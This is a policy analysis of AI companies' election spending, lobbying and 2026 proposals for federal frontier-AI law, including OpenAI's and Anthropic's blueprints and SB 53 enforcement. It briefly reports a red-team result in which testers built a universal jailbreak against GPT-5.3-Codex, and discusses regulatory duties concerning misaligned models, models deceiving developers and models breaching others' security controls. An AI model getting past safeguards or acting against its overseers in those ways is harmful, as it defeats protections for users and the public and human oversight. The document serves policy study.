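People and companies in AI have put far more money into elections than into registered lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million donated ahead of the 2026 midterm elections to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The donations are roughly 30 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, although much of the donated money came from investors.

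Two networks of super PACs dominate. The table also includes the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that opposed New York's RAISE Act.

| Group | Known backers | What it wants | Main spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; about $10 million in the general election |
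| Public First | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million | Stronger safeguards | About $15 million for Bores |
| American Innovators Network | Andreessen's and Horowitz's firm, Andreessen Horowitz | No RAISE Act | Over $250,000 in lobbying contracts and $100,000 in digital advertising |

The two networks' biggest contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Voters were therefore not simply rejecting AI regulation. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and most of the Republicans either side backed in the closest races lost.

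These groups' aims show who wants more regulation and who wants less, but not how specific each wants it to be. Donations are also imperfect evidence of what a company wants. The Brockmans' gifts are personal, though OpenAI's president presumably knows the company's interests well. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections. A New York Post story, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026), puts the total at $40 million. Even with that condition, a group that receives money for its other work can spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

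Some of the spending is hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis.

Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* used New York state disclosures and technology companies' advertising archives to trace the American Innovators Network's campaign in 2025, while Governor Hochul was deciding what to do with the bill. One lobbying contract promised "hyperlocal activation services", including online petitions, community outreach and recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". The group spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements about the RAISE Act, and the advertisements appeared more than six million times. It spent between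 $57,000 and about $70,000 more on Facebook, where some advertisements offered viewers a form letter to send to Hochul.

The advertisements presented the bill as bad for startups and warned that "overregulation" could eliminate thousands of jobs. But the bill's original $100 million threshold for spending on computing power excluded nearly all startups. Transformer describes no complaints that a duty was too detailed or too vague, which would be an unlikely subject for advertisements aimed at voters.

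Bores told Transformer that the leading AI companies had received two early drafts of the bill and that some had engaged with them substantively. He said that certain California venture capital groups declined to suggest edits and then paid to defeat the bill. Bores was hardly neutral, but if his account is right, the companies' comments on the drafts would reveal more about their preferences than all the advertising. Disclosure forms do not include those comments.

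### Is the dispute really about which government regulates?

The super PACs' stated aims fit a different explanation of the lobbying, which is that companies care less about the content of the rules than about which government writes them. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, bases this argument on OpenAI's conduct. Lehane calls the industry's turn to state lawmaking "reverse federalism", while Brockman helps fund a network that wants a federal law to override the states. OpenAI has also asked for mandatory federal rules and asked California to strengthen a state law it once fought. Stan argues that a constant concern with "who holds the pen" explains these positions, which look contradictory if OpenAI simply wants less regulation or only federal regulation.

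Other evidence supports the simpler version of the argument. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes blocking state rules as a main purpose of the super PACs that OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz support.

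Neither OpenAI's lobbying report for the end of 2025 nor Anthropic's two for 2026 mentions preemption or state law, though one might expect preemption to feature prominently if it were the main fight. The table sorts the 25 entries on the first issue page of Anthropic's April–June report by subject.

| Subject | Entries |
|---|---|
| Defense, national security, cybersecurity and procurement | 8 |
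| Export controls, chips, and *distillation* (training a model on another model's outputs) | 6 |
| Jobs and the economy | 4 |
| Energy, health care and the federal budget | 3 |
| Child safety | 2 |
| AI regulation, standards and oversight in general | 2 |

Only the last two entries refer to AI regulation in general. One of them reads "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which could cover preemption, a testing rule, a broad safety duty or all three. A preemption clause could also be in a larger bill, such as the annual defense act, which Anthropic lists. The number of entries does not measure effort, since one could cover a single email and another three months of meetings.

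OpenAI asked for preemption in writing in October 2025, but its lobbying form for that quarter does not mention it, so the absence of the word "preemption" from a filing proves very little. The filings do show that federal lobbying covers much more than disputes over federal and state authority. It also covers export controls and military procurement, which would be federal matters in any case.

A company's preference for federal over state regulation also doesn't settle whether it objects to specific rules. It might prefer Congress because it wants one set of duties instead of several, because it expects federal duties to be looser, or because it expects to have more influence over the drafting. Only the first reason is unrelated to what the duties require. Asking whether the company would support the same law at the federal level, a test Mowshowitz proposed for SB 1047, would help distinguish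 these reasons.

### What interviews and released documents add

Much corporate influence never has to appear on a disclosure form. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation toward its own interests at the public's expense. They asked what capture would look like in US AI policy, which companies were influencing the process, and how.

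The experts were mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that stressed some goals too much over others. They most often mentioned these channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews that raised it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
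| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status, which makes officials more inclined to defer to a company | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Lobbying reports mostly cover the second channel. A company that persuades officials that safety science is too immature for detailed rules may have won the argument before anyone drafts a rule. A conference talk or university grant could help it do so without generating a lobbying report. But the interviews record what 17 experts believed, not how much influence companies had, and they took place before spending surged in 2025 and 2026.

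Documents released under freedom of information laws can supply wording that lobbying disclosures leave out. In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper about the draft AI Act. Time magazine obtained the paper from the European Commission through a records request, and Billy Perrigo reported on it there in June 2023.

In the paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The draft placed its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have put generative AI in that category if its text or images could pass as human work. It thought a separate duty to label AI-generated content and tell people when they were dealing with a machine would be enough. It also argued that some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions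 or exam questions, should not count as high-risk. Finally, it wanted companies to be able to update their systems quickly for safety reasons without a long reassessment first.

Most of these requests were about how much the law should cover. OpenAI was willing to accept the labeling duty, which is about as specific as the duty it opposed. Only the request about updates clearly rests on adaptability. The problem is real, since a slow approval process could delay a safety fix. But granting the request would also have let a company change its model before an official checked the change, so its merits depend on what counts as a safety update and who decides.

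The law later came closer to what OpenAI wanted on several of these points. Other companies and governments wanted similar changes, so the paper does not prove that OpenAI caused them. It does show which clauses OpenAI wanted changed and why, whereas an entry in the Transparency Register would have shown little more than an interest in the AI Act. Disclosures are good evidence of how much effort a company made and whom it approached, but they support a claim that it preferred principles to rules only when matched with a text like this one.

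## What developers proposed in 2026

Eight days apart in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed outline of the federal law they wanted. Both asked for binding duties on companies like themselves. This was a large change for OpenAI, which had proposed a "purely voluntary" federal partnership the year before. The two companies disagreed most over whether the government should be able to stop a release.

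A federal law had begun to look possible by then. On June 1, the White House issued an executive order that directed agencies to develop a classified process for assessing frontier models. Participation was formally voluntary, but the order went further than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Three days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was the most significant bipartisan attempt at a federal AI framework so far, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter June 26 2026* (2026).

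### OpenAI's blueprint, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) lists seven minimum requirements for a federal law and builds on the California, New York and Illinois laws. It focuses especially on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors.

| Clause | What OpenAI settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
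| Evaluations and safeguards | The risks to test for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, misalignment and progress toward recursive self-improvement | Which tests to run, which safeguards are "appropriate" and how much risk may remain |
| Transparency | A published framework, plus reports on evaluations, safeguards and release decisions | How much detail to publish |
| Audits | One a year, by an independent third party | The "common standards" auditors would apply |
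| Incident reports | Unauthorized access to sensitive model weights counts | The deadline, and how serious an incident must be |
| Security of weights | Protection against outsiders and insiders | How strong an attacker the protection must withstand |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation for reporting credible concerns | Remedies for employees who suffer it |
| Accountability | "Enforceable consequences", and no "blanket safe harbors" from liability | The size of penalties and the standard for liability |

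Like the state laws, most of the clauses specify exactly what a company must produce but only broadly how safe it must be. OpenAI went further than the states on stolen weights by dropping their condition that a theft is reportable only if serious harm follows. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI, had objected to similar wording in SB 53 the previous summer. In 2025, OpenAI had asked for safe harbors for companies that comply with recognized standards. Its new wording rules out blanket protection from liability for severe harms, but not narrower protections.

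The most important proposal would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release by CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluator, once it has enough expertise and staff. CAISI would examine what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and could recommend changes. OpenAI said CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

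If a developer ignored a published warning and its model then contributed to a disaster, the developer's lawyers would still find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable care. But the warning would not protect anyone before the disaster.

OpenAI also proposed that the law set a deadline for each CAISI evaluation. If CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI did not suggest a number of days. As an example, the deadline might be 30 days, with each evaluation taking all 30 and CAISI having staff for two at a time. If five developers each submitted a model in the same week, three could release theirs before the government finished testing them.

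OpenAI had good reason to want a deadline. Without one, an underfunded agency could hold up a useful model for months, and a hostile administration could do so deliberately. But instead of granting permission automatically when the deadline passes, the law could extend the deadline once, or let the developer release the model while CAISI finishes its work. OpenAI chose automatic permission, which leaves the public with the whole risk of a slow agency.

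Other parts of the blueprint would reduce that risk. Independent assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine developers' security, monitoring and internal use of highly capable models, whether or not a release was due. OpenAI also asked Congress to give CAISI permanent legal authority, more funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. OpenAI would have little reason to ask for a better-staffed evaluator if it wanted to rely on missed deadlines.

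In return, Congress would preempt state laws that regulate the same frontier risks, a version of which OpenAI had already requested in 2025.

### What OpenAI added between July and November

In July, OpenAI was still worried about states doing too much. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, urged states to copy the shared core of the three existing laws and warned that extra provisions would cause "policy creep". He wanted to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems, rather than to states. He also objected to an "undefined federal process". The administration was testing models before it had finished its testing framework, and Lehane wanted settled standards, timelines and procedures that would specify what the regulator does.

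By September 9, OpenAI was asking for more. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety regulation based on models' capabilities and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Developers would have to monitor for misaligned behavior, meaning that a model pursues an objective in ways that violate human intent or established limits. They would also have to "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". "Effective" is as broad as "appropriate", but "demonstrate" is more demanding because the developer would have to prove that its safeguards work, rather than a regulator having to prove that they don't.

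Lehane was more specific about one kind of incident. If a model under development or evaluation got around another organization's security controls without permission, and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or data, the developer would have to notify that organization promptly in writing.

The same post describes a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate", a test that OpenAI's Astra model had to pass before wider use inside the company. This was OpenAI's own procedure, and Lehane did not ask Congress to require it. He did want governments to agree on "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, and such an agreement might eventually make a test like this a legal requirement.

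Lehane also endorsed four California bills, acknowledging that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them. He attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. The endorsements are limited evidence that OpenAI is willing to accept duties, because as Lehane described the bills, only one, on children's use of companion chatbots, would clearly place direct duties on a company like OpenAI. Of the others, one would set up a process for designating independent assessors, another would regulate auditors, and the third would require companies that sell synthetic DNA or the equipment to make it to follow screening standards. All four had already passed the legislature, so an endorsement could no longer affect their wording.

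On November 1, two days before the midterm elections, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI would soon promote "speed limits" for AI, meaning mandatory safeguards on the most powerful systems, intended to keep people in control. Lehane did not say what speed OpenAI would limit or how anyone would measure it, so at this stage the proposal was closer to a principle than a rule.

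OpenAI said it shifted because models had become much more capable, which is believable. But the politics had also changed, and since August Lehane's team had been collecting proposals for a Washington in which Democrats were likely to hold more power. Both explanations fit the timing of the shift, so the timing can't show which mattered more.

### Anthropic and the power to block a model

Anthropic called for a stronger government role. In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models be regulated as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would test each model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release.

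Amodei also said Anthropic had asked for so little regulation before because the risks in 2023 and 2024 were still too unclear for a detailed law to target well. Anthropic had therefore supported transparency laws that would produce evidence for better-targeted rules later. He thought this evidence now existed, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown how much frontier systems could do in cyberattacks.

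In August 2024, Anthropic suggested waiting two to three years for a more prescriptive law, and it asked for one 22 months later. A developer that wants principles only because safety methods are immature would be expected to do this.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay contains many precise duties. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to publish a risk report every six months, report critical incidents within 15 days, certify each year that they had followed their safety framework, and start using an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. Penalties would grow with repeated violations and, unlike California's, with the company's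 worldwide revenue.

Anthropic kept the duties about substance broad. For example, a security program must be "scaled to the consequences of compromise". One of these broad duties is unusually easy to check. A member of the public who reads a risk report should be able to reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone with access to everything the developer knows. No rule could list every fact the report might need to include, but the independent evaluator would see both the published and unredacted versions and could say publicly whether the published one was misleading.

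The framework is less definite than Amodei's essay about blocking. Anthropic listed it under "possible approaches", and invited legislators to mix and match the powers and the limits on them. An agency could act in four situations:

- the developer had not completed or published the required documents or evaluation
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator had too little time or access
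- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use.

One of the optional limits is "cabined discretion", under which the agency could not act on its own view of the risk. If a qualified evaluator with good access concluded that a model was safe enough, the agency would have to allow its release even if government scientists disagreed. This would stop officials from inventing a danger to punish a company they dislike, but it would also give the evaluator most of the power that Amodei's comparison with aviation seems to give the government. Anthropic saw that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to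 developers at random.

### The draft bill that leaked in October

Anthropic turned its framework into a draft bill and shared it confidentially with a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the draft and reported on it on October 16, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the framework's proposals. The table shows several differences between the bill and the framework, based on Bot Mutiny's summary and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

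| Subject | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Published standards, with licensing and random assignment as options | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; the developer may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Risk that justifies blocking | A "significant risk" of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
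| Who decides | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | A federal court, "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator |
| Later changes | An agency reviews yearly which developers the law covers, and might make rules | Commerce can never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model |
| State laws | Preemption only by a rigorous federal law, and only for specific functions | Overrides state frontier AI laws, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

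Anthropic took the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from California's SB 53, where they describe the disasters a developer must plan for. In Anthropic's draft, they are the minimum harm the government must prove, along with imminent risk, before it can stop a model. If tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but no one was known to be trying, a California developer would have to address this in its safety plan. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce might struggle to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent.

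Several safety advocates objected. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving it available. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Hashim praised the draft's provisions on company security and containment failures but criticized its rigidity, because only Congress could update the regime if Commerce could not set standards and states could not pass stronger laws.

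Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a post reproduced at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the company would revise the preemption language to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a developer can shut a model down. He defended the use of courts, comparing it to how US law handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers, but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used when it's needed". He was also open to reconsidering the 50-person threshold.

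Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with workplace safety because a factory accident is terrible but limited, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to reverse. He said the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. He also worried that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

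Anthropic had some reason to fear broad government power. In June, the administration had required government approval before any foreign national could use two of the company's newest models. According to FGS Global, Anthropic said the order effectively forced it to switch the models off for every customer, and it disputed the seriousness of the flaw that prompted the order. That experience explains why Anthropic would want a judge to check the government's reasons, but it doesn't justify having the judge ignore the evaluator's expertise or barring Commerce from ever setting standards for evaluators.

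### Amodei's November principles

Six weeks after the leak, on November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described an "early outline" of a much stronger law. It followed an essay in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he had argued that developers must slow the rate at which their models improve. The new outline has five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

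- a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
- mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license
- evaluators embedded in every frontier company, with access similar to an employee's
- a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry

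Under the second element, the government could block a model's training and internal use, as well as its commercial release, if it posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wanted a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but he did not repeat the draft bill's requirement that the risk be imminent.

Amodei also changed Anthropic's emphasis on state law. He wrote that a federal bill should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He added that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability if it fails to exercise reasonable care (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He was therefore asking to keep the reasonable care standard, one of the broadest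 principles in American law, alongside the new rules.

The speed limit could become a fairly simple rule. Amodei's example is a waiting period during which a developer could not use a much more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Such a rule is easy to state, but to check compliance, an outsider would have to know when training ended and what the company's researchers then did with the model. Embedded evaluators could find this out, but a state attorney general relying on published reports could not.

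Between the leak and the essay, Democrats won both houses of Congress and critics attacked the draft. Anthropic may have been responding to either, or it may have needed time to turn a new idea into policy. Cimino had said in October that the company was still working out how to write Amodei's pacing proposals as legislation. A revised bill would be better evidence than an outline. If the bill still required courts to give the evaluator no deference, the November principles would be a smaller change than they seem.

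Self-interest is another possible explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A limit on every developer's speed could help the leader stay ahead, but it would also slow the leader's own next model. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no law required it to.

### The Great American AI Act and the other developers

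Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. It would require third-party evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and it includes standards and licensing requirements for those evaluators, according to Hashim. It would preempt state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but leave child safety and some other subjects to the states. Unlike Anthropic's draft, it does not try to stop state legislatures or courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Congress would require an outside assessment and decide who may carry it out, without writing every test into the statute.

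Lehane responded for OpenAI in July, calling the legislators' work "a productive step forward" and many of its provisions "worthy of support", but he did not say which ones. The Act's combination of outside checks and preemption is close to what OpenAI had requested in June.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Its October draft treated preemption mostly as the FRONTIER Act does, but its rules for evaluators would have been easier on developers. By the end of November, Amodei's view that states should be free to go further was hard to reconcile with the preemption in either text.

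Anthropic also disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts Senate proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic presumably favored it more, since its own framework calls for regular evaluations of the same kind. OpenAI supported independent audits in Massachusetts but preferred that the federal government require technical risk assessments. Independent audits need much less scientific judgment than deciding whether a model is dangerous, so a developer can consistently accept state audits and still resist state-mandated evaluations.

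There is less evidence of the other large developers' positions. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published a paper in July, and Lehane presented its ideas as support for an international framework led by the United States. According to Karpf, xAI's Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's September plan, but his reaction to an essay does not commit xAI to any clause in a bill. The clearest evidence of Microsoft's and Meta's positions on specific duties is still from 2025, when Microsoft signed the EU Code of Practice and Meta refused. Neither choice shows whether the company would accept an American regulator with the power to block a model.

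### Broad duties, precise limits?

The table compares the main company proposals of 2026.

| Proposal | Main duty | Specificity | Who fills in the detail | Power to block | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Evaluation by CAISI before release; yearly audits | Broad on safeguards, precise on CAISI's limits | CAISI for tests and assessors; the developer for safeguards | None | Yes, once a comprehensive federal framework exists |
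| OpenAI, September | Monitor for misaligned behavior; notify victims of intrusions | Broad on monitoring, more precise on which intrusions count | Congress, with industry standards in the meantime | None proposed; "shared safety bars" for slowing or stopping | States keep acting until Congress does |
| Anthropic, June | Test for four risks; independent evaluation | Precise thresholds and deadlines, broad safeguards | An agency and independent evaluators | Yes, with optional limits | Narrow, and only by a rigorous federal law |
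| Anthropic, October draft | Independent evaluation | Precise on when the government may act | Evaluators and courts; Commerce may not set standards | Only by court order, for an imminent risk | Yes, for state frontier AI laws |
| Amodei, November | Assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits | Broad | Government agencies and organizations they license | Yes, including training and internal use | Mostly a federal floor |

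OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's October draft fit the suspicion that developers want their own duties worded broadly and the limits on regulators worded precisely. Under OpenAI's blueprint, safeguards need only be "appropriate", but CAISI could not block a model and would lose its chance to evaluate one before release if it missed a deadline. Anthropic's draft left evaluators to certify themselves but set a numerical minimum for the harm that Commerce had to prove.

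The other proposals fit less well. Anthropic's June framework sets numerical requirements for the company's own reporting and uses a lower computing threshold than the states do, so it covers more models. Some of its most careful limits restrict Congress's power to displace state law, which protects regulators. In November, Amodei used the broad phrase "unacceptable risk" for the government's power to block. A company worried only about official discretion would have wanted a definition.

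The type of document also affects how precise it is. A bill needs exact language about who can go to court and what they must prove, while an essay can leave those details for later. Lawmakers also have ordinary legal reasons to be precise about coercive power. An order to withdraw a product can ruin a company, so even people who want strong regulation may want the statute to define when officials can issue one.

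A more revealing test would be whether a developer accepts a precise limit on how dangerous its own models may be. None of the five proposals sets a probability of catastrophe above which the developer must hold a model back. This could be because companies want to keep that decision, or because nobody can yet measure such a probability well enough to put it in a law.

### Leaving the detail to an agency

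In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organization, examined what it would take to make each provision of OpenAI's blueprint work. It identified problems with the blueprint's order, definitions and force.

The problem of order arises because some parts of the blueprint can be put in place much faster than others. Congress can override state laws the day a bill takes effect, but CAISI would need years to develop evaluation methods and a system of certified assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology warns of a period when the state laws are gone and the federal regime does not yet work. Companies could keep publishing frameworks and reporting incidents under federal law from the start, but states could no longer strengthen those duties while CAISI was getting ready.

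Several key terms also lack definitions. OpenAI never defined "severe risk", although the term determines what developers must evaluate, which whistleblowers the law protects and who is liable. There is also no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. OpenAI would have CAISI develop those measures later, together with the companies that CAISI will be measuring.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the strength of the evaluation requirement depends on whether CAISI can finish evaluations on time. It also questions the need for a new industry of private assessors, since with roughly five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent.

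These criticisms are serious, but they don't justify writing every test into the statute. An agency can revise a test much faster than Congress can, and it can use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that legislators could not put in a public law. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, making a similar point about Anthropic's leaked draft. Purser said that if Congress is going to preempt many state safety laws, it should at least create a federal regime that can evolve.

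This argument works only if the agency can issue binding standards for terms such as "appropriate safeguards". OpenAI's blueprint only partly meets this condition, because CAISI could develop safety standards and certify assessors but could not make a developer follow its recommendations for a particular model.

Delegation can also be slow. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Congress could guard against this by writing temporary definitions into the statute and letting the agency replace them. It could also delay preemption until CAISI has published its evaluation methods and shown it can complete evaluations on time. Developers that want a single national standard would then have a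 strong reason to help CAISI meet those conditions.

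## Whether broadly worded commitments can be enforced

California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework. This turns a previously voluntary promise into a legal duty, and the company's wording determines what that duty is. Until an agency supplies definitions, the framework is usually the most detailed safety text that binds the developer.

Not every promise becomes law this way. The statutory text in AGORA defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risks. An executive's statement in an interview probably falls outside that definition, though a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk might cover it. A developer that promises more than its rivals also gives the state more grounds to sue, which is a reason to write cautiously.

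### What an attorney general must prove

To win a penalty, the attorney general has to show:

1. what the framework promised on the day in question
2. what the company did
3. that the two differ
4. that the difference violates the statute

If a framework promises two-person approval for every export of model weights, the attorney general can prove a violation with just the framework and an export log that is missing a signature, without arguing about AI safety. The same log might prove nothing if the framework promises only "robust" controls, because the company could say that approval by one careful person is robust enough.

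It can be hard to establish what a framework required. Developers may revise their frameworks and have 30 days to publish a material change, so the attorney general has to work out which text applied at the time. The wording may also have more than one reasonable meaning. SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally to serve its purposes, but it has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. A judge might borrow from contract law, where courts often read unclear wording against whoever drafted it, or might hesitate to fine a company for following a reasonable reading of its own document.

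The company holds most of the evidence for the second step. A developer that redacts what it publishes must keep the unredacted information for five years. The attorney general can subpoena that information, but only if someone suspects a breach.

The ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so an honest mistake can still be a violation. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, so a judge can treat one missing signature as minor.

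### Precise, conditional and broad promises

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, rates models by how dangerous their capabilities are in areas such as cybersecurity. The two ratings that trigger extra safeguards are High and, above it, Critical.

OpenAI's promise about Critical models is fairly precise. It will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards suited to that level, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. Once OpenAI rates a model Critical, the attorney general could easily prove a breach with the date of the rating, the date of the new standards, and computing logs showing that training continued in between. But OpenAI does the rating, and if it never rates the model Critical, the attorney general has to prove that it should have. The definition of Critical is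 much less precise than the promise to halt.

A second promise applies when the company uses a model heavily for internal research. The framework then requires safeguards against the model acting deceptively or working against its developer. OpenAI says that a High rating in cybersecurity triggers this duty only "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. To prove a breach on that reading, the attorney general would need records of the safeguards in place and evidence that the model had this ability. The state has the burden of proof, so a condition that nobody can measure favors the company.

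The broadest commitment is in the introduction to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, where the company promises to "confirm internally and show externally that the safeguards are sufficient". OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this sentence merely describes the document. If a court treated it as a promise, the easiest breach to prove would be procedural, for example that OpenAI never determined whether the safeguards were sufficient or never published anything about that determination. Proving that the safeguards were insufficient would be much harder without internal messages in which OpenAI's staff said so.

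The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with its coding model, illustrates the difficulty. It describes tests of the model's safeguards against misuse by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past safeguards that works on many different requests. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests. OpenAI still concluded that it had sufficiently minimized the risk from undiscovered jailbreaks, partly because its monitoring could catch people who used them. The attorney general could call that conclusion unreasonable but could not point to a success rate that OpenAI had promised to stay below.

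| Promise | Evidence that would prove a breach | Hardest thing to prove |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise:** "halt further development" of a Critical model | The rating, the date of the new standards, and logs of continued training | That the model was Critical, if OpenAI did not rate it so |
| **Conditional:** misalignment safeguards for a High model "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | Records of the safeguards in place, plus autonomy tests or logs of long unsupervised runs | That the model had enough autonomy |
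| **Broad:** show "that the safeguards are sufficient" | No determination on file, or internal documents admitting that the safeguards were inadequate | What "sufficient" means |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The conditional promise led to what may be the first public test of SB 53. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold, but applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out the possibility.

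Five days later, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the High rating required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

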